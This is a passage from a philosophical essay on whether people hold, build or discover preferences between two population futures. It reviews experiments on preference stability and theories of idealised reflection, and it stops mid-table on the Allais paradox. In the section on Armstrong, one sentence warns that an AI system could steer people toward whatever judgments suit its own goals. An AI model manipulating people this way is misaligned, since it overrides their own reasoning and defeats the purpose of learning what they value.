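Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, examined a method that AI developers use to learn people's moral views, which is to survey them once and train a system on the answers. Online participants read about two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared every time. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to spot.

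In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had waited five years, and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited seven, and could work 30 hours. They also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. Participants chose A 63 per cent of the time. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, the average participant made her own usual choice in this pair 86 per cent of the time. In the easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, she did so at least 99 per cent of the time.

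These figures measure something different from Jenke and King's 23 per cent, but two of a participant's answers to this pair, picked at random, would differ roughly a fifth of the time, so the two studies' results are close.

In each of the three hard pairs, between 15 and 23 participants were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent, and only three or four split their choices about evenly. More than a third made their usual choice around 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Someone flipping a coin would rarely be that consistent over 20 repetitions, but someone with a fixed view would be more consistent. This supports the idea of a real but noisy preference, at least for kidneys.

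Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, such as years gained or time waited, and used the weights to give every patient a score. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the participant's choices were. Unusual choices took longer than usual ones, so haste probably didn't cause them.

People may waver on close calls because they are indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues suggest, or because they have a preference gap. A method that gives every patient a score can't represent a gap and would record it as a near tie. Slightly improving one patient's prospects would help to distinguish indifference from a gap, but the researchers didn't try it.

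A second analysis suggests that people's preferences are less stable. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from two models of the same person matched 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the mismatch comes from error in the models, since the figure was only 89 per cent even for an imaginary participant who follows one rule perfectly.

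Choosing between A and B is like choosing between kidney patients in that it concerns strangers, requires no sacrifice from the chooser and brings no feedback. So we might expect similar noise on close calls, and the easy pairs suggest that nearly everyone would prefer A+ (future A with slightly better lives) to A every time. But a kidney patient's prospects are easy to picture, and the participants saw hundreds of similar pairs. The sample was also small. About a third of the people recruited dropped out or answered too few questions to count, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

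### Patience over months

Researchers have also repeated questions about personal time preference, usually choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. The psychologist Kris Kirby reported in 2009 that people's discount rates correlated at 0.77 over five weeks and 0.71 over a year. The economists Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger surveyed about 1,400 people over two years, with real money at stake. The overall pattern of answers hardly changed, and most people gave answers fairly close to their earlier ones, though some did not.

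Impatience about money seems to be a lasting trait for many people. But a high correlation only shows that people's ranking by impatience stayed roughly the same. If everyone's discount rate had doubled, the correlation would be the same. These people also have a lifetime of experience in waiting for money, spending it too early and regretting it, while nobody has had that experience with the year 3000. Even a stable discount rate could not rank A against B, because they have the same date.

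No published study seems to have asked the same people the same questions about outcomes centuries away more than once. Such a study would be cheap to run, but participants would remember a bare choice between 10 billion and 30 billion people more easily than one pair of kidney patients among 60. Researchers would need to hide that choice among dozens of others about the future, include some easy pairs like A and A+, and return to the same participants at least ten times.

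Even ten identical answers wouldn't prove that a respondent had the preference before the first session. She could be working out her ranking of A and B each time from the same considerations and getting the same result. A person who multiplies 17 by 6 whenever she is asked will also give the same answer each time, without having known it beforehand.

### How people might build an answer

Many psychologists think this is what usually happens when a question is unfamiliar. Zaller and Feldman, for example, suppose that a person holds many conflicting considerations and answers from whichever come to mind. Her answers change because different considerations come to mind at different times, though each answer may be sincere.

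Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave an early account of the problem in *Knowing What You Want*. When an issue is complex and unfamiliar, people may have only vague or contradictory values about it. Any questioner will then influence the answer, whether he means to or not. To learn how someone feels, he may have to work through the issue with her and admit that he is helping to create her values. Even great care may not remove the contradictions.

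Fischhoff later described a range of positions on how much people know about their own values. At one end, people have "articulated values", a ready answer to any survey question. At the other, they have only "basic values", a few general ones from which they must infer everything else. Articulated values are more likely when a subject is familiar, simple, widely discussed and important to the person's own life, and when she has experienced the outcomes herself. The choice between A and B meets almost none of these conditions, unlike buying bread, which meets most of them.

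Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, apply the same idea to surveys that ask what people would pay for clean air or wilderness. They rank goods by how much experience people have of buying them, from groceries through cars and houses to endangered species. For the least familiar goods, people may hold strong values that they have never translated into money. They therefore argue that survey designers who want a price should see themselves as architects who help build a value rather than archaeologists who uncover one.

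They illustrate this with an experiment on the social cost of various kinds of death. One group stated the cost of each kind as a multiple of a $1,000,000 loss to society, and another as a multiple of a $10,000 loss. On average, the first group put an alcohol-related death at 0.91 times the $1,000,000 loss, or about $910,000, and the second put it at 0.89 times the $10,000 loss, or about $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average ratios correlated at 0.94. People seemingly had no idea what any of the deaths was worth in dollars, though they had a fairly clear sense of which were worse.

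Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other explanations. Perhaps people treated the standard as the middle of a rating scale and ignored the dollar sign. Even then, the researchers were wrong to expect a dollar value, and they could not have discovered their mistake from a survey with only one group.

Query theory gives a more detailed account of how people construct preferences. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. According to the theory, a person asks herself a series of questions, one at a time, such as what is good about having the object and what is bad about it. She answers the first question most fully, partly because she is fresh and partly because the reasons she has just listed make it harder to think of opposing ones. Sellers begin with the object's merits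 and buyers begin with its drawbacks, so they arrive at different prices.

The experimenters had participants list their thoughts as they decided, and scored the order of those thoughts from −1 (every reason against having the object came first) to 1 (every reason in favour came first). Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the experimenters had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the difference between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. Elke Weber, Johnson and colleagues then applied the theory to waiting. People who could have a gift certificate now wanted a lot of compensation to put it off, while people due to get it later would give up much less to have it sooner. This difference also disappeared when the experimenters reversed the order of people's thoughts.

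Nobody appears to have tested query theory on the year 3000. Researchers could tell one group that the world is heading for A and ask whether they would rather have B, and do the reverse with another group. The theory predicts that each group would think first of the merits of the future it was told to expect, and would be inclined to keep it.

### Random numbers and orderly answers

Answers that people build on the spot are often orderly, as Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in experiments in 2003. They showed 55 students wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price, said whether she would pay it, and then stated the most she would pay. Some of the purchases were real. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with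 $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a less attractive trackball, and the better wine above the worse one. In other experiments, people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises through headphones. An arbitrary starting figure affected how much they asked for, but they sensibly asked for more when the noises were longer. Ariely and colleagues called the pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The first answer is partly accidental, but a person remembers it and keeps her later answers consistent with it. An economist who saw only the later answers might take them for signs of a settled preference.

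The size of the effect is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only very weak effects. Perhaps their participants knew roughly what the goods cost in shops and relied on that instead of the random number. Lives in the year 3000 have no shop price, so a random number might have more influence there, but this is an untested guess.

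In the surveys on future lives, people's answers responded sensibly to the length of the delay and the number of lives at stake, but the overall weight they gave to the future varied greatly with the format of the question. Coherent arbitrariness would explain this. A person may know that saving 200 lives is better than saving 100, and that she cares somewhat less about people further in the future, without knowing how much less, so her answer depends on the format of the question. However, most of these surveys compared different people, and coherent arbitrariness is a claim about how one person's answers relate to each other.

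### Preferences waiting to be found

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Faced with a new task, they act on impulse and make odd choices. As they repeat the task, with real incentives and feedback on the results, their choices become more stable and start to reflect their underlying preferences. If he is right, the anomalies that psychologists find are due to inexperience with the task.

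The economist John List gave people at a sports memorabilia market one of two similar items and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced traders mostly kept whatever they had received, which is hard to explain if they already knew which item they preferred. Experienced dealers swapped about as often as one would expect if ownership made no difference. Practice seems to have removed the endowment effect, which query theory was designed to explain.

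But practice doesn't always uncover a settled preference. In one of the experiments with unpleasant noises, Ariely and colleagues had participants bid against each other repeatedly. Each group came to agree on a price, but groups that had begun with a high figure still wanted more than groups that had begun with a low one, so the agreed prices were no less arbitrary. It may matter that the memorabilia dealers had years of outside experience to draw on, while the students had only their own bids and each other's.

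In 2008 the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson defended what he called inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things that may lie dormant until the right object comes along. Someone who tries a new food and loves it has learned something about herself, and it would be strange to say that the menu constructed her enjoyment. Simonson thought his colleagues found constructed preferences everywhere because their experiments concentrated on the influence of wording and context and paid little attention to what people like once they have tried it.

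Baron (1997) argues in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that someone may care about wild animals without knowing what an oil spill does to sea otters. If a survey asks what she would pay to prevent the spill, she has to construct her answer by guessing at the facts, but her concern for the animals may have existed before the survey. Baron thinks researchers could measure that concern better with more time and information.

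This is a good reason not to assume that everyone who gives unstable answers lacks a settled preference. It applies less to A and B, because the question specifies the outcomes and leaves fewer facts to guess. Many people who fully understand both futures will still have to decide how much numbers matter compared with quality.

Baron also describes a problem that could affect the choice between A and B. In a study of car safety devices, people were willing to pay only about 20 per cent more for a device that would cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that would cut it by 4 in 100,000. They seemed to respond to the importance of safety and give little weight to the size of the reduction. B has three times as many people as A. If respondents treat both simply as "billions of people", they will lean towards A, but this won't show that they care more about quality than numbers.

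### With no practice and no feedback

These accounts imply different patterns when a respondent chooses between A and B repeatedly. If she has a non-attitude, her choices should look like coin flips, and swapping the order of the descriptions shouldn't shift them in any particular direction. If she constructs a preference each time, her choices should depend on the order, the numbers she has just seen, and which future the interviewer presents as normal, but they could be very consistent as long as the question stays the same. If she has a preference to discover, her choices should be erratic at first and then, with practice, settle on the same answer wherever she began.

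A respondent can practise answering questions about the year 3000, but she gets no feedback to correct her. Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, we would therefore expect her to keep answering like a beginner, however long she practises. We would expect roughly the same under the construction account, so erratic answers to a far-future survey can't settle the dispute between the two.

A better test would be to assign people at random to two groups, present A as the normal course of events to one and B to the other, and then give both the same long and varied exposure to the question. If the groups still differed afterwards, the starting point would have helped to create their preferences. If they ended up with the same spread of views, that would count in favour of discovery, though not decisively, because the arguments both groups read may have persuaded them rather than revealed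 preferences they already had.

If people have dormant preferences, as Simonson proposes, a person might be disposed to love life in B and hate life in A but never learn it, because she will never live in either. Even if she did learn it, it isn't obvious that knowing which world she would enjoy should decide which world she wants to exist for billions of other people.

A settled preference is more likely to lie in her basic values. Most people want others to have good lives and would rather avoid suffering, and they probably wanted this long before anyone asked them about the year 3000. These values are enough to rank A+ above A, but ranking A against B also requires weighing the number of people against the quality of their lives, which she may never have had a reason to do.

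## The claim that reflection would reveal a preference

Someone who cannot rank future A (10 billion people at welfare level 60) against future B (30 billion at level 30) may feel that she just hasn't thought about it enough. With more facts, more time and a clearer head, she would surely find out which one she prefers. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. She already has values that bear on the choice between A and B.
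2. She lacks a ranking only because ignorance, inattention or muddled thinking gets in the way.
3. Reflection would remove those obstacles without changing her values.
4. With the obstacles gone, her values would produce the same ranking however she went about reflecting.
5. So reflection would reveal a preference that is already hers.

Premise 1 is hard to deny because nearly everyone cares to some extent about how other people's lives go. The other premises are less certain, and how much they must establish depends on what "reveal" means.

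She may already hold the preference without having noticed it, like someone who tosses a coin to settle a choice and feels disappointed when it lands on heads. Or she may hold values that imply a ranking she has never worked out. Suppose she scores a future by adding an eighth of its total welfare, in billions, to its average welfare. A gets 60 + 600/8 = 135 and B gets 30 + 900/8 = 142.5, so B ranks higher on her values. Or reflection may produce a new preference that her values didn't imply, for example by getting her to decide for the first time how much the number of people should count.

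If reflection produces a new preference, the conclusion is false, though she may still be glad to have one. In principle we could tell these cases apart. A preference she already held should have left some trace in her feelings or behaviour before anyone asked. If her values imply a preference, she should reach the same one by any sound line of reasoning, while a new preference may depend on which line she followed.

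### Concern that people had not noticed

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives perhaps the best reason to think that people care about the future more than they realise. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks that most people would be dismayed, even though they would already be dead when it happened, and that many would lose interest in what they are doing now. A cancer researcher might see little point in going on, because a cure may be decades away and most of its benefits would come later still. The same goes for reforming an institution, putting up a building or having a child.

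Much of this dismay would be about loved ones who die in the collision. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody in the novel has to die early, yet people sink into apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds this believable. He contrasts this with real life, where everyone now alive will die before very long and no government treats that as an emergency. He concludes that in some respects we care more that strangers come into existence than that we and the people we love survive.

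Scheffler argues that people in the novel despair not just for the selfish reason that the last generation will have nobody to look after it in old age, since the prospect would still be a catastrophe if robots could provide all the care. He also doubts that the shock of the news explains the reaction, because people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have had much confidence in their activities.

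Scheffler admits that these are guesses about how people would feel, and by "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes. A reader who feels dismay at the asteroid might also have acquired the concern from the story. But Scheffler points out that people already write wills, try to keep traditions going, and work on projects that will succeed only after their deaths. This suggests that at least some of the concern was there before they heard the story.

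If Scheffler is right, many people who seem indifferent to questions about the year 3000 may prefer either A or B to a future in which humanity has died out. Humanity survives in both A and B, so this preference doesn't help to choose between them. He also thinks few people would respond to the asteroid by adding up the good and bad consequences of human extinction. If their concern is that human history should go on, the difference between 600 billion and 900 billion units of welfare may have no bearing on it.

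It is also unclear how far ahead the concern reaches. Scheffler recalls a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a nine-year-old boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler takes it as a fact that such remote events don't trouble us, and suspects that we don't know how to fit them into our thinking about what matters. To stay calm, we seem to need only that humanity will last for a good long time after us. He doesn't say whether a thousand years is long enough. A reader could imagine the asteroid hitting in the year 3000 instead of next century, then in the year 10,000, and see when it stops bothering her.

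### Mistakes and inconsistencies

People can also be wrong about what they want because they are wrong about the facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who wants to drink the liquid in a glass until he learns that it is poison, and of someone who wants to see a man hanged until they learn that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. It seems natural to say that better information shows these people what they really want.

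The same thing could happen with A and B. Someone might recoil from B because she imagines life at level 30 as miserable, although by stipulation it is well worth living. Once she corrects the mistake, she may find that she prefers B. Like the thirsty man, she has kept her values and changed only her beliefs about what would satisfy them, so her case fits the argument well.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a woman called Cindy, who wants average welfare to be as high as possible. This view has strange implications. For example, it implies that adding happy people makes the world worse whenever everyone else is even happier. If Cindy learned more about these implications, she would switch to wanting total welfare to be as high as possible. But it isn't clear that she wanted this all along. We could say that her deeper values favoured total welfare only if we had some reason to trust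 her reaction to the strange cases more than her old principle.

Inconsistency raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone holds three views, each of which seems reasonable:

- A is better than B.
- If we add people whose lives are worth living and nobody else is affected, the result is at least as good as before.
- Of two futures with the same number of people, the one with more welfare, shared more equally, is better.

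Adding 20 billion people at level 10 to A gives a population M. The second view implies that M is at least as good as A. M and B both have 30 billion people, but M has 800 billion units of welfare, shared unequally, while B has 900 billion, shared equally. The third view therefore implies that B is better than M. So B is better than A, which contradicts the first view. This is a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox.

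A person who reflects carefully will discover that she cannot keep all three views. If she gives up the first, she can conclude that B is better. If she gives up either of the others, she can keep preferring A. To be consistent, she only has to give up one of them, so premise 4 holds in her case only if one view matters less to her than the other two, and she may never have compared how much they matter to her.

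### The fully informed self

Philosophers have tried to specify what kind of reflection would show what a person really values. They imagine her information and reasoning improved, which is called idealisation, and ask what she would then want. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article that attacks such theories, explains that on a full-information account a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself if she completely understood her situation and the lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellectually.

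Richard Brandt proposed one such account in 1979. He asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the moments when they could make a difference. Nobody may influence her with praise, punishment or loaded language. Someone who fears all dogs after one bite, for example, might lose that fear by repeatedly recalling how few dogs bite. With these rules, Brandt tried to secure premise 3 by letting facts and logic change her desires while keeping other people's values out. But he allowed only information available at the time, and nobody alive today has much information about life in the year 3000.

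Peter Railton's account, from 1986, has no such limit. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his own body would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to do, rather than what the informed self would want for himself, because their needs may differ. For example, a fully informed traveller would not need a guidebook, but he might want his uninformed self to buy one.

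Brandt's and Railton's accounts concern what is good for the person herself, so to apply them to A and B we have to ask what her informed self would want her to want for other people. The informed self would know how people in each future live and govern themselves, and what they enjoy. This knowledge could well change her mind, and if it did so by correcting false beliefs, that would support the argument.

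But she might learn all this and still not know how to weigh the number of people against their quality of life. Carlsmith notes that many people are drawn to full-information accounts because they agree with David Hume that we can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone. If so, even knowing all the facts wouldn't be enough.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that nobody could be informed in the way these accounts require. Her examples are choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and one in business. A person would come to love and hate different things depending on which she chose. To know fully what both the religious and secular lives are like, she would have to see the first as a believer does and the second without belief, and she cannot do both at once. If she lives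 the religious life first and then the secular one, she will look back on her faith as someone who no longer has it, which is different from having it. So there may be no single viewpoint from which she could understand and compare all the lives.

A defender could answer that a novelist can understand both believers and atheists well enough to compare their lives, even if she understands neither perfectly. Such imperfect understanding seems to be enough for many everyday choices. The answer is less reassuring for A and B, where the lives belong to people born a thousand years from now, and the comparison may depend on what it is like to grow up among 30 billion others.

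Rosati also doubts that the informed self has any authority over the actual one. According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, so they cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Someone may have ideals that conflict with her motives. Beaulieu replies that we can count those ideals among her motives. A person who wants to become less selfish can then ask what a less selfish self would choose. But if her ideals conflict with each other, she still needs a way to decide between them.

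### Which kind of reflection counts

Carlsmith was drawn to idealisation, but came to doubt that it could give people an authoritative standard for their own values. One of his worries concerns premise 3. He compares people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written its goal, making paperclips, in one part of its code. If they make the robot cleverer, they can check that part to see whether the goal is still the same. We can't check a person's values this way, because their desires, habits and principles are mixed together. Idealisation is supposed to make the mixture coherent, and on the theories in question, the result is what the person really values. We therefore can't reject a procedure for giving the wrong answer.

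Yet some procedures, such as brainwashing, are clearly unacceptable. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks reading it would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. If her ideal self must have full information, it seems that self must have read the novel, but then gaining information may also mean changing her values.

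The problem gets worse the more information the person is supposed to have. Knowing everything relevant might require a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with such a brain, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons no human could understand, and who assures him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. This being started out as Carlsmith and has learned a great deal, but he has no way to tell whether it sees something precious or has simply become alien to him.

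The order in which a person learns things could also matter. Suppose she adds a share of total welfare to average welfare, as before, and starts with a share of 0.1. She prefers B if the share is above 0.1 and A if it is below. She then reads two books, each of which moves her halfway towards the share its author recommends. One author stresses numbers and recommends 0.18, and the other stresses quality of life and recommends 0.04.

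| Order of reading | After the first book | After the second book | Preferred future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, then quality | 0.14 | 0.09 | A |
| Quality, then numbers | 0.07 | 0.125 | B |

She has the same information either way. If she keeps rereading the books in turn, she will change sides every time. She could stop this by averaging the two recommendations, which would put her at 0.11 and make her prefer B, but she would first have to decide that averaging is right. Real readers are more complicated, and a careful one would notice that she always agrees with the book she read last. But the example shows that premise 4 can fail even when a person makes no factual mistake.

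To avoid this, we need a principled way to choose the procedure. Carlsmith considers basing it on the person's actual attitudes. If she trusts calm thought more than strong emotion, her ideal self would think calmly. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about A and B. This method also treats her current views about reflection as beyond criticism, although people sometimes change those views when they see where they lead. Someone who has insisted on simple principles may reconsider when one requires her to give up something she values deeply.

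Using the procedure that she would choose if she were idealised is circular, because we would need to know how to idealise her before we could find out which one that is. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by voting under the best rules. Her approval of a procedure after going through it is not enough either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

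Checking each step of the procedure leads to a regress. Suppose a person's real values are whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies had approved every step. We could also require a hundred copies, a million years, or a third group to supervise the second. In ordinary life we can stop checking when more checks aren't worth the trouble. That reason for stopping doesn't work here, because the procedure is supposed to define the correct answer, and it might have given a different one if it had gone on.

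Carlsmith concludes that a person must at some point choose for herself instead of looking for a standard to obey. That doesn't follow if every way of reflecting would lead her to the same answer.

### If the procedures agree

The order in which she reads the books may not matter if everyone who reads enough of them reaches the same view. Two people who learn a city from opposite ends will eventually draw much the same map, and perhaps moral reflection is similar. But the mapmakers agree because the streets are there whatever they draw. Defenders of idealisation theories usually deny that there is any independent fact for reflection to track, so they need another reason to expect agreement. Shared human psychology might lead people to agree, but that would need evidence.

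Another argument for acting as if the procedures will converge is practical. If they do, a person who ignores them will miss the right answer, and if they don't, she loses nothing by following one of them. This argument is reasonable for someone who has no idea what she thinks about A and B. It is weaker for someone with firm convictions, because open-ended reflection might lead her to give up something she would now fight for. Many people who have no view about A and B do have firm convictions about suffering or freedom, and they could lose those while looking for a view about population size.

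Partial agreement among a person's idealised selves may be enough for some purposes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake even if they disagree about much else. Similarly, we could say that a person prefers one future to another if every acceptable way of reflecting would lead her to rank it higher.

Suppose the acceptable procedures would lead her to add different fractions of total welfare to the average, ranging from a twelfth to an eighth. A beats B by 110 to 105 at a twelfth, but loses at an eighth, where B scores 142.5 and A scores 135. Because the procedures disagree, she has no preference between A and B by this test. Raising everyone in A to level 62 wouldn't give her one, since B would still win at an eighth, by 142.5 to 139.5. If everyone in A were at level 64, A would beat B at every weight in the range.

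Reflection of this kind would teach her that she prefers some versions of A to B, and roughly how good those versions have to be. But it would reveal a preference gap between the original A and B, rather than the preference that was claimed. The result also depends on which procedures count as acceptable. If we exclude those that give a weight above a tenth, all the rest will favour A or leave her indifferent, so whoever chooses the acceptable procedures can largely decide the outcome.

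### Three judgments about a distant situation

It also matters whose situation she reflects from. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn what people want, gives the example of a person who says, "If I were poor, I would save instead of spending," but who would actually spend. Her statement correctly reports what she now thinks a poor person should do, but it is wrong as a prediction. Armstrong also warns against answers that rest on a false picture of the situation, such as saying that if she were poor, she would ask her personal accountant for advice.

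His example separates what a person would judge in a distant situation, what she now thinks she would judge there, and what she now wants for that situation. A woman might, for instance, love the quiet valley where she grew up.

| Question about the year 3000 | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What would she judge if she had grown up in B? | B is better, because she is used to crowds and loves the life around her |
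| What does she think she would judge? | A is better, because she would hate the crowds |
| What does she want now? | B, because more people would get to live, even if she would be unhappy there |

Reflection could improve each of these conflicting answers without making them agree. Learning how people adapt to crowded cities might correct her prediction, but it wouldn't show that the woman who grew up in B has the right to decide, since a woman who had grown up in A might be just as attached to A.

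Armstrong points out that even the judgment a person would make in a distant situation may depend on how she got there. Someone made poor by medical bills may see saving differently from someone made poor by a bad investment. A person who grew up in a prosperous district of B may judge B differently from one whose parents fled there to escape a flood. An AI system that acted on the judgments people would make later could steer them along whichever path led to the judgment that suited its goals.

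What she now wants seems the most relevant of the three to the choice between A and B, because she is the one being asked. But it can't be entirely separate from the other two. If she wants people in the year 3000 to be content with their world, her view should depend partly on what they would think of it. And if she has no view about what to want for them, she can't get one just by predicting how she would feel in their place.

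### When reflection confirms a weak concern

Scheffler's thought experiments suggest that people may find they care more about the future than they thought. But a person could reflect well and find that she cares only a little about people thousands of years away, and that she has good reasons for this. Riedener tries to give such reasons in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*.

His reasons rest on two assumptions: that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship, achievement and virtue, not just pleasure or satisfied desires, and that people in the very distant future will lead radically different lives, which we can neither imagine nor do much to shape. He doesn't think that time matters in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. He also doesn't think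 it is enough that future people are not our friends or relatives, because we ought to care a good deal about unrelated strangers alive today.

Riedener's argument about authenticity begins with Leah, a Zen teacher who finds meditation tedious and doesn't really understand Zen philosophy. Riedener thinks something is wrong with her life because she acts for the sake of a value she doesn't genuinely appreciate. He suggests that we would be in a similar position if we tried to promote the good of people in a million years' time. They might enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. We couldn't appreciate this, and we don't even know what things would be good for them. We know roughly what we are trying to give people alive today, but with these future people we could care only that their lives go well, whatever that involves.

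His other argument is about meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. When they finally meet, Egan says that Imani's life gives as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's. Riedener thinks this is false, even if Egan could have predicted how well Imani would do. Imani's friendships and love of music reflect Djamila's care and character, but hardly anything about Egan. Someone who helps people in the very distant future is more like Egan than Djamila, because countless events beyond her control will determine what is good about their lives.

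An obvious objection is that this is self-indulgent, because if you can help somebody, it shouldn't matter how authentic or meaningful helping is for you. Riedener answers with the example of Kaya, a politician in Eritrea who is good at improving schools and cares deeply about it. She could do slightly more good as a consultant who gives her money to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms, a cause that means nothing to her. But she may stay in politics out of loyalty to her fellow citizens, not for her own sake. This is convincing when the difference in the good she could do is small, but less so when it is enormous. Riedener claims that it can still be right to put people alive now first, however many future people are at stake, but this relies heavily on the thought that a life spent wholly on distant goals would be badly alienated.

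He thinks we should probably do much more for the future than we do now, and that people might authentically care about the long-term flourishing of humanity as a species. That is close to the concern Scheffler describes, so the two philosophers disagree less than it first appears. A person could care a great deal that humanity survives while caring less about how well each distant individual's life goes.

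Riedener uses "far future people" to mean people living perhaps ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, so his arguments apply less clearly to people in the year 3000. They may well still have friends, make music and bring up children, and we can appreciate those things. His argument about meaning applies better to them, because almost everything that makes their lives good will still be beyond our control.

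Idealisation affects the two arguments differently. A fully informed self who could sense magnetic fields might love schmusic, and would then lose one reason to care less about people who enjoy it. But if we follow Railton and ask what this informed self would want for her ordinary self, she might still advise it to concentrate on goods it can understand. So whether reflection strengthens a weak concern or confirms it as weak could depend on which version of idealisation we use.

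Someone who cannot rank A and B could accept Riedener's reasons and so form a considered view about how much effort to devote to the distant future, perhaps only a little. She could hold that view for the rest of her life and still not know whether she would prefer that effort to go towards A or B.

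## What changes when people actually reflect

The claim that reflection would reveal a preference is partly a prediction about people who reflect, so experiments can test it. Suppose many of those who cannot rank future A (10 billion people at welfare level 60) against future B (30 billion at level 30) hold values that already favour one of them. If an experimenter got these people to reflect, we would expect to see four things:

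- Their answers change, or they reach an answer where they had none.
- The new answers settle, so that further thought or a repeat a month later leaves them as they are.
- The route makes no difference. People who reflect in different ways, or hear the arguments in a different order, end up with the same spread of views.
- People endorse the change afterwards, when they can compare their new answer with their old one.

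No single result would be enough to show that people discover their preferences through reflection rather than decide on them. An answer may stay the same because it was right the first time, and people can be grateful for a change that a skilful persuader brought about. People don't have to agree with each other either, because their values may differ, although agreement would make it easier to believe that they had all discovered something. The experiments below don't cover preferences about the year 3000, but they show how reflection affects people's answers to other questions.

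### A minute to think

*Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023) documented people changing their minds about giving money to strangers. In each round, a participant could keep $1 or give it up so that a stranger received $X, where X ranged from 0 to 10. Half the games were dictator games, in which only the participant decided, and the rest were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the stranger had the same choice.

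Participants had 60 seconds for each decision and could change their answer as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 60 seconds at random and paid out according to the answer in place at that moment. If there was no answer yet, neither person got anything. Participants therefore had an incentive to enter a gut reaction immediately and replace it as soon as something else seemed better.

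Over the minute, people became less generous when giving was wasteful and more generous when it did a lot of good. In the dictator games, the estimated share of people who gave fell by about 3 percentage points when the stranger would receive nothing, and rose by 8 points, from roughly 69 to 77 per cent, when the stranger would receive $10. These shifts are fairly small. Only 16 to 23 per cent of people changed their answer in any one dictator game, and about a third of participants did not change an answer in any of the ten games.

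People's first answers already depended heavily on X, with about 15 per cent giving at the lowest values and over 60 per cent at the highest, so they probably weren't just hitting a button at random and then correcting it. Kessler and colleagues also ran a version in which the participant owned both accounts, so that giving up $1 to get $X was simple arithmetic. About as many people changed their answers in that version, but the changes went in no particular direction. Those who changed took about 13 seconds to reach their last answer, compared with 21 in the dictator games. So at least some of the people in the dictator games were probably doing more than arithmetic.

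It is harder to say whether the new answers had settled. Most people who changed their answer did so only once, but they had only a minute to think. Kessler and colleagues cite another experiment in which a whole day to think had no effect on generosity. People also still disagreed after a minute, with almost a quarter keeping the dollar when giving it up would have got a stranger $10. Nobody asked participants whether they approved of changing their minds, although leaving an answer in place while money depends on it is a mild form of approval.

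The experiment doesn't show whether deliberation would favour B, which has more total welfare. The number of people was fixed at two, so whatever gave the larger total also gave the larger average, and a growing concern for efficiency is just as consistent with a preference for A. The participants never had to decide whether it is good for there to be more people.

### Choices that break a principle

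An experimenter can also show people that their choices conflict with a principle they find attractive. The best-known case involves Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. The economist Maurice Allais presented him with two choices, which we can set out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
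| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

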